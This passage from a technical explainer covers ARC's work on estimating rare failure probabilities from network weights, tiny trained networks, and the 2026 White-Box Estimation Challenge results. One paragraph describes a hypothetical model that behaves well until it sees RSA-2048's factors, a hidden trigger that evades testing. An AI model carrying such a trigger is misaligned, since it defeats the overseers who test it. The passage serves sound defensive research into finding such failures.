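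If the scores behave like coin tosses and each method checks 10,000 numbers, sampling has a typical error of 0.01 and the alternative has an error of about 0.00003. But if nearly all the unchecked scores were +1, the alternative would still give an estimate of approximately zero, while sampling would give the right answer. According to the conjecture, such a pattern always has an explanation that could serve as advice. The conjecture is compatible with the hardness results for exact averages, because it requires only the accuracy of sampling and allows for the advice being hard to find.

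For rare events, the accuracy of sampling is a very low standard, because answering zero already meets it when p is below 1/N. A proof of the conjecture would therefore not, on its own, provide useful tail estimates. The Center hopes that understanding a network's structure would give much more accurate estimates than sampling. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a failure that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The failure has probability 10⁻¹⁸, so finding it by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ inputs. Estimating the three probabilities separately and multiplying them takes about three million inputs.

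David Matolcsi, who used to work at the Center, objected to this kind of calculation in 2025. Suppose a model misbehaves when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. Assuming independence gives a probability of 8 × 10⁻¹² for all three, but if they always occur together, the true probability is 25 million times higher. The correlation depends on which prompts people write, so even a perfect analysis of the weights might not reveal it. The Center's usual reply was that an estimate only has to be as good as what the model itself "knows" about the correlation, but Matolcsi never found out exactly what that meant during his year there.

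### Results on tiny trained networks

Some evidence comes from trained networks, but only very small ones. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *AlgZoo*, a collection of models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. It includes recurrent networks, which read a sequence one number at a time and reuse the same weights at each step. These networks are trained to find the position of the second-largest number.

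The smallest network the researchers describe has ten parameters and reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁. It makes a mistake about once in 13,000 inputs, and they derived this rate from the weights:

1. The network has ReLUs and no biases, so the difference between its two output scores is linear within each of several wedges of the (x₀, x₁) plane.
2. In the two wedges that contain the line x₀ = x₁, the difference is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ agree to about one part in 2,048.
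3. The network's decision boundary is therefore tilted away from the correct line by about 1/4,096 of a radian in each wedge, or 1/2,048 in total.
4. Gaussian inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction, so the error rate is 1/(2π × 2,048), or about 1 in 13,000.

This is a successful estimate of a fairly rare failure in a trained network. Sampling would need about 1.3 million inputs to estimate the failure's probability to within 10%. But the estimate comes from examining the linear regions one by one, not from propagating moments, and the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. For a network with 32 parameters, the researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the work and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling.

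They could not do this for a 432-parameter network that takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. They worked out that some of its neurons track running maxima, but 11 of its 16 hidden neurons remained mostly unexplained, and they could not use what they knew to produce a competitive estimate of its accuracy. ARC says that matching sampling here would be a major breakthrough, even though errors that occur 4.7% of the time are far from rare.

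In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) put the chance of achieving the Center's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%, and added in the discussion that "we can't yet succeed even for the simplest networks". A reader replied that a private tool had calculated the 432-parameter network's accuracy as exactly 0.953019, the same as the sampled value. A calculation from the weights alone should differ slightly from a sampled value because of sampling error, so the perfect match suggests that the tool was reproducing the errors in a particular sample.

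Winer guesses that networks like these may be no harder to estimate than random ones, and possibly easier, if the method can be tailored to them. An algorithm that works for every trained network has to be harder, because untrained networks are a limiting case of trained ones. As of mid-November 2026, the Center's blog listed no later results on trained networks, and the contest it launched that year is about random networks.

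### Training on a propagated estimate

Such estimates would be useful during training because a network ordinarily learns only from the inputs it is trained on. Suppose a failure has a probability of 10⁻⁹ and a loss of 10⁹. It adds 1 to the expected loss, but a training run with ten million random inputs has only a 1% chance of including it. In the other 99% of runs, training doesn't adjust the weights to avoid the failure. Wu and colleagues argue that training on a propagated estimate could still make the failure less likely, an advantage that extrapolated estimates also offered for language models.

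Their distillation experiment, in which a small network learned to imitate a larger random one, is a first test of training in this way. For each output, with A from the larger network and B from the smaller one, the loss is

E[(A − B)²] = (E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

so covariance propagation (K = 2) supplies everything it needs. Both networks had four hidden layers, and training took 256 steps.

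Wu and colleagues suggest another possible reason, besides the loss of randomness in the weights, why this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. The propagated loss has no noise, but its bias can push the weights in the same wrong direction at every step, whereas the errors in the sampled loss tend to cancel over many steps because it is correct on average.

This bias could be much more harmful with tail probabilities. Consider an output that is normal with standard deviation 1, except that on one input in 100,000 a rare neuron adds 10 to it. The output exceeds 6 with a probability of about one in 100,000, but the Gaussian tail formula with exact moments gives one in a billion. Training can lower this estimate 75-fold by shrinking the ordinary variation by 10%, which hardly changes the true probability. The rare neuron contributes only 0.1% of the variance, so the gradient does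 little to remove it. Matolcsi also worried that unless the estimate is very reliable, training will optimise the number without making the model safer. The distillation experiment doesn't test for this problem, because its loss depends only on means and covariances and involves no rare event.

Some of Matolcsi's other doubts now have less support. In 2025 the Center's extrapolation methods performed worse than importance sampling on language models, but Parulekar and Liu's scoring later reversed that ranking. The threshold experiment also showed a clear gain over plain sampling, though only on random networks. In 2026 Christiano returned to an earlier post by Matolcsi, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, and wrote that the Center's answers had become bolder and easier to falsify.

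One objection would remain even if the estimates were accurate. In an old example of Christiano's, a model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factorised. Any input distribution that a tester can write down today gives those factors an astronomically small probability, so even a perfect estimator would give a risk close to zero. The resulting training signal would be too weak to have much effect alongside all the others. The Center acknowledged the problem, but Matolcsi knew of no proposed solution.

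## How error builds up over many layers (theory and the 2026 contest)

The networks in the threshold experiment had four hidden layers, but modern networks often have dozens. Each Gaussian closure adds some error, which each later layer can enlarge or shrink. Theory gives only loose bounds on the total error. The best evidence on depth comes from a 2026 contest in which participants estimated the average outputs of random networks with 32 layers.

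### A recursion for the error

Let eₖ be the distance between the true and estimated distributions after layer k. The layer receives a distribution that is already slightly wrong, and the closure then replaces the result with a Gaussian. By the triangle inequality,

eₖ ≤ aₖeₖ₋₁ + δₖ.

Here aₖ is the layer's amplification, the largest factor by which it can increase the distance between two distributions, and δₖ is the new error from the closure. If a and δ are the same at every layer and the input distribution is exact, then after L layers

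error ≤ δ(1 + a + a² + … + aᴸ⁻¹).

Suppose each closure adds an error of 0.1. After 32 layers, the limit on the total error is 1.0 if the amplification factor a is 0.9, 3.2 if a = 1, and 20 if a = 1.1, so a small change in amplification matters more than a small change in the closure.

The value of a depends on the distance measure. For total variation, a is at most 1, but δ is close to its maximum because a ReLU layer outputs many exact zeros and a Gaussian gives none. An invertible weight matrix preserves this difference even when each pre-activation looks normal by itself. For Wasserstein distance, a can be as large as the layer's steepest slope. A wide layer with He initialisation can stretch a vector by a factor of up to 2.8, so the upper bound for 31 such layers is about 10¹⁴.

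Real errors grow far less than this, typically by a factor close to 1 per layer. Random weights of variance 2/n stretch a typical vector by √2, and the ReLUs then block the half of the neurons that are off, which brings the vector back to its original size.

Kuang and Lin's theorem for networks with many layers has the same gap between worst and typical cases. Adding up the layers' errors preserves the one-layer theorem's order of ε⁴ for any fixed depth, where ε is the scale of the input noise, but the constant depends on the depth. When a test function h of the output is written as a function of an earlier layer's activations, each layer in between can multiply h's fourth derivative by the fourth power of that layer's slope, by the chain rule. A slope of about 2.8 gives a factor of 64 per layer, or about 10⁵⁶ over 31 layers. A bound with this constant would be uninformative unless ε were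 below about 10⁻¹⁴.

Averaging over random weights gives a more useful prediction. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error of cumulant propagation with maximum order K is proportional to (L/n)ᴷ for L layers of width n. Doubling the depth would then multiply the squared error by 4 for K = 2 and by 8 for K = 3, and doubling the width as well would cancel the increase. If every layer added the same error in the same direction, the squared error would grow like L². The L³ growth conjectured for K = 3 would mean that later layers add more error than earlier ones, presumably because the omitted cumulants also build up.

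The formula may also explain why higher orders did worse in the narrow, deep networks (up to 12 layers) that Wu and colleagues tested. If the squared error is really (cL/n)ᴷ for some constant c, raising K reduces it only when cL/n is below 1.

For networks with random weights, Thompson and colleagues write that five layers are enough to significantly distort the output distribution of deterministic variational inference, and that the method is competitive on benchmarks only with one or two layers. Width probably matters too, since only the narrowest of the five-layer networks in the 2018 tests looked wrong.

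### The contest

The Alignment Research Center and AIcrowd opened the White-Box Estimation Challenge in May 2026. Each entry is a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network without biases and estimates the mean activation of each neuron in the last layer over standard normal inputs. AIcrowd scores an entry by its mean squared error multiplied by the share of the computing budget it uses, with a minimum value set for that share. The final ranking uses networks that participants have not seen.

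AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) set the width at 256, the depth at 32 layers and the budget at 2.72 × 10¹¹ operations per network. This budget is enough to run the network on about 65,000 random inputs, and plain sampling with that many inputs has a squared error of about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷.

AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reported that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. ARC had strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling.

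Participants explained why in write-ups on the contest forum. One participant, who uses the name jamesrahenry, summarised the write-ups with the help of a language model in *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026). Participants' measurements below come from that census unless another source is named. It covers only what people chose to publish. The leader on the final public board of Phase 1 had a squared error of 3.6 × 10⁻⁸, about a fifth of the best published results, but had not explained the method by the time of the census.

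### Most of the error is inherited

A participant called amalgonim separated the error of the last closure from the error of everything before it, by replacing some of the propagated statistics with true ones:

| Statistics of the last pre-activations | Squared error of the estimated mean activation |
|---|---|
| Propagated mean, true variance | 7.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| True mean, propagated variance | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
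| Error floor with two moments | about 9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| True cumulants up to the third | 8.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| True cumulants up to the fourth | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ |

The floor did not depend on the computing budget and was about 40 times the error of plain sampling on the same draws. It is probably the error of the last Gaussian step alone, because another participant, keenanpepper, got 8.1 × 10⁻⁷ after supplying the true means and covariances at every layer. If so, that step accounts for only about 1% of the error in the first row, and the rest comes from error already in the propagated mean. A third participant, trim_qewas, found that 95% of the error at each step was carried forward from the previous step.

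In the last two rows, higher cumulants help a great deal when they are exact, but going beyond the fourth made the estimate worse, as expected of an asymptotic series. A sign error caused several of the results that led some participants to conclude that even the third cumulant was harmful. Those calculations used a plus sign for the third-cumulant term, which is −σ × skewness × αφ(α)/6 for a ReLU whose pre-activation has standard deviation σ and mean ασ.

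The participant hyojun_kwon found that errors in the mean neither grow nor fade from layer to layer. In a ReLU network without biases, an error in overall scale cannot fade. If all the estimated means and standard deviations are 1% too large after some layer, every later estimate is also 1% too large, because the network and the formulas both scale with their input.

Much of the error is of this kind. According to the census, a participant named pscamillo multiplied the outputs of covariance propagation by a single number, 0.992, and cut the squared error about threefold. This matched the accuracy of third-order propagation with a five-hundredth of the computation. The size of the gain makes sense because the activations have a mean square of about 1, so an excess of 0.8% gives a squared error of about 6 × 10⁻⁵. Another team independently found 0.993, but nobody has derived the number from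 the formulas. The factor is a fit to random networks of one shape, so there is no reason to expect the same value in a trained network.

### Why depth hurts propagation more than sampling

In *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE*, a forum discussion of keenanpepper's entry, jamesrahenry compared basic moment propagation with sampling at 35 combinations of width and depth. Sampling got the same number of operations, which at width n pays for about 2n runs. The table gives the squared error of propagation divided by that of sampling (medians over random networks, for three of the five widths):

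| Layers | Width 64 | Width 256 | Width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 3.24 | 1.04 | 0.34 |
| 48 | 2.42 | 1.07 | 0.78 |

Propagation performs much better than the other method in shallow networks, but it loses this advantage as depth increases. The advantage lasts to a greater depth in wide networks than in narrow ones. The two methods perform equally well at the network size used in the contest.

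Propagation still did poorly in the contest because sampling was allowed many more runs there. At width 256, sampling gets only 512 runs in this comparison, while the contest allowed about 65,000. Extra runs make sampling more accurate, but covariance propagation can't use the rest of the compute budget. With the whole budget, sampling's squared error is about a hundredth of the value in the first row of the previous table.

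The natural way to use more compute is to raise the order of the method. For the organisers' third-order method, hyojun_kwon measured a 46-fold gain in accuracy at depth 4 but only a 1.3-fold gain at depth 32, where the method was also unstable. The census does not give the baseline for these gains. Successive doublings of the depth multiplied the method's error by 3.1, 7.9 and 11.8. The conjecture of Wu and colleagues implies a factor of 8 for every doubling, which is close to the average but does not account for the growth in the factor.

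Team Puffi fitted a power of the depth instead, and found exponents of 2.7 for K = 3 and 4.1 for K = 4, close to the conjectured 3 and 4. At 32 layers the fourth-order method still had less than half the squared error of the third-order one, but it needed roughly a hundred times the contest's budget. Team Puffi then built a method that stores a heavily compressed version of the fourth cumulants. It beat both methods, with an exponent of 2.2, and used about half the budget, but its error was still eight times that of the team's best method for choosing sample inputs.

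### Corrections that make things worse

The recursion gives an upper limit because it assumes that all the errors are in the same direction. In covariance propagation they partly cancel, which makes the method hard to repair. For example, if one layer makes an estimate 3% too high and the next lowers it by 2.5%, the result is only about 0.5% too high. Correcting only the second layer would raise the final error to 3%.

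Participants encountered this repeatedly. jamesrahenry found that later layers damped random disturbances to the calculation but amplified systematic corrections, with a ratio of about 16 to 1 between the two effects. trim_qewas built a model that predicted most of the error in each layer's standard deviations (R² = 0.84), but got the best results without using its predictions. Supplying the true variances in the middle of a tuned calculation made the answer 8.5 times worse.

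The corrections worked when jamesrahenry fitted them to the whole calculation as it ran, with each layer's correction already in place when fitting the next. This reduced the error of the basic method 8.4-fold. *Phase 1 write-up*, the account of that entry, reports a final squared error of 5.9 × 10⁻⁶, still nine times that of plain sampling with the full budget. Corrections of this kind require thousands of similar networks with known answers. Such a collection is easy to produce for random networks, but an analyst studying one large trained model doesn't have one.

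### What did better

The most accurate published methods ran the network on carefully chosen inputs. In a network without biases, the output for any given direction of the input is proportional to the input's length, so

average output = (average input length) × (average output over all inputs of length 1).

The first factor is a known constant, about 15.98 for 256 inputs. Several entries use this split, including *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations* (skibidi toilet, 2026), which estimates the second factor with a cubature rule.

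The standard choice was a set of 66,048 directions, made up of 129 sets of 256 perpendicular directions and their opposites. Directions from different sets always meet at the same angle or its supplement. The unscented transform uses one of these sets, with its opposites, plus a centre point, so this rule is in effect 129 rotated copies of the transform without the centre point. The rotations fix the problem that a single copy has with products of inputs, and the rule is exact for polynomials up to degree five. At least four teams built it and got squared errors of around 2 × 10⁻⁷, a third of plain sampling's. One participant, kaileh57, proved that for infinitely wide networks of this depth, no fixed rule with nonnegative weights and the same number of directions can have an expected error more than 0.0233% below this rule's.

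Moment propagation was still useful as an aid to other methods. Team SOX used a low-compute version with the diagonal approximation to sort neurons into those that are almost always off, those that are almost always on, and the rest. The first group needs no computation and the second is linear, which leaves more computation for the third. This brought the squared error to 2.2 × 10⁻⁷, and a participant who combined it with a similar set of directions reached 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. However, the shortcut would be dangerous for tail estimates, because it treats a neuron as off if its mean is more than three standard deviations below zero. Such a neuron can still be on for one input in 1,000, and a rare failure may depend on those inputs.

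Others used propagation as a control variate, which corrects for bad luck in the choice of samples. If Y is some quantity inside the network whose mean is known, the corrected estimate is

(sample mean of the output) − β × (sample mean of Y − known mean of Y).

With the best β, this multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between Y and the output. Activations in later layers correlate more strongly with the output, so they make better controls, but their means have to come from propagation, which gets less accurate with depth. A participant called mliston measured both effects and found that a control at layer 24 removed 45% of the squared error when its mean was almost exact. Controls at later layers removed even more with almost exact means, but did worse with propagated ones.

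An early layer was the best compromise. hyojun_kwon used layer 6 and reduced the squared error 2.4-fold on networks held back for testing. Team Puffi propagated moments through layer 9 and used the result to correct its estimate from the 66,048 directions, which cut the error by a further 18%. hyojun_kwon also calculated that knowing the means at the second-to-last layer exactly would reduce the error 110-fold.

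### Wider and shallower networks

For the second phase, AIcrowd changed the networks to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons to make cumulant propagation more competitive. This lowered L/n from 1/8 to 1/64. If the conjecture holds, the squared error should fall 64-fold for K = 2 and 512-fold for K = 3.

The change worked. *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, describes a third-order entry that ranked about tenth on the public board, with a squared error of 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ using a quarter of the budget. Plain sampling with the full budget of 65,536 runs would have an error of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, some 50 times higher. This estimate uses the variance of the activations in the infinite-width limit, 0.07. Team Puffi's figures imply an error of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ for the standard third-order method in Phase 1, so the error fell around 560-fold between the two sizes. The agreement with 512 is partly luck, because 504aldo's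 version includes its own improvements, but it gives the conjecture some support.

A simpler entry averaged two estimates, weighting covariance propagation 0.75 and sampling 0.25. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) reports a score 24.85% below its baseline, presumably propagation alone. If the two errors are uncorrelated and sampling's expected squared error is three times propagation's, these weights minimize the expected squared error of the average, which is then exactly 25% below propagation's. An analyst who has enough compute for some sampling therefore has little reason to use only one of the two methods when estimating a mean.

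### From means to tails

The contest scored estimates of means, so its errors must be converted into errors in tail probability before they apply to rare events. If the estimated mean of a Gaussian output is wrong by d standard deviations, the estimated probability beyond a threshold z standard deviations away changes by a factor of about exp(zd), which is 1.5 for d = 0.1 and z = 4.

The standard deviation here is the spread of one neuron's activation over random inputs, and it shrinks with depth. AIcrowd's documentation page *ground truth* gives a variance of about 0.18, apparently for the 8-layer networks of the warm-up round, and a squared error of 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ for covariance propagation. The error in the mean is then 0.014 standard deviations, which changes the tail probability at four standard deviations by 6%. In the 32-layer networks the variance is only about 0.04, judging by the error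 of plain sampling. The squared error of 7.1 × 10⁻⁵ then corresponds to an error in the mean of 0.04 standard deviations, which changes the same tail probability by 19%.

Part of this growth requires no new error. As different inputs pass through a deep random network, their activations become more similar, so the mean becomes large compared with the spread. A 1% scale error therefore amounts to about 0.015 standard deviations after four layers and 0.05 after 32.

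Even so, 19% is small for a tail estimate. A method can finish far behind in a contest on means and still estimate the mean accurately enough to be useful for tail probabilities. For 504aldo's entry, the error in the mean changes the probability at four standard deviations by only about 0.2%.

The score is much less sensitive to the spread and shape of the distribution. If a neuron is almost always on, its mean activation nearly equals its mean pre-activation, whatever the variance or skewness. Only about 66 of the 256 neurons in the last layer had a mean within two standard deviations of zero, where variance and skewness matter. We can still use their effect on the score to roughly estimate the skewness and the errors in the variances. Including the true third cumulant removed a squared error of about 8 × 10⁻⁷, so the third-cumulant term has a typical size of 0.0009. With standard deviations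 of around 0.25 before the ReLU, that requires a typical skewness of about 0.2. The same reasoning for the propagated variances suggests errors of about 2% in the standard deviations.

| Source of error after 32 layers | Typical size | Effect on the estimate at four standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.04 standard deviations | 1.2-fold |
| Standard deviation | about 2% | 1.4-fold |
| Ignoring skewness | about 0.2 | 5 times too low, or 20 times too high if the skewness is negative |

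(The last row uses a gamma distribution and its mirror image.) These figures could easily be off by a factor of two, but their order is probably right. It agrees with the threshold experiment, where ignoring the third and higher cumulants caused most of the error after only four layers. amalgonim also found that the part of the departure from a Gaussian that hurts accuracy arises at the first ReLU and does not grow after that. So in random networks, depth mainly worsens the estimate of the mean, while the tail estimate suffers more from this early departure from a Gaussian.

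The error sizes in the table are averages, and the errors of individual networks vary widely. These averages also depend on He initialisation, which holds the typical amplification per layer near 1. Training can change that amplification. If it were 1.1 per layer, an error from the first layer would be 19 times larger by the 32nd. An error of 0.04 standard deviations would become 0.77, enough to change the probability at four standard deviations about 20-fold.
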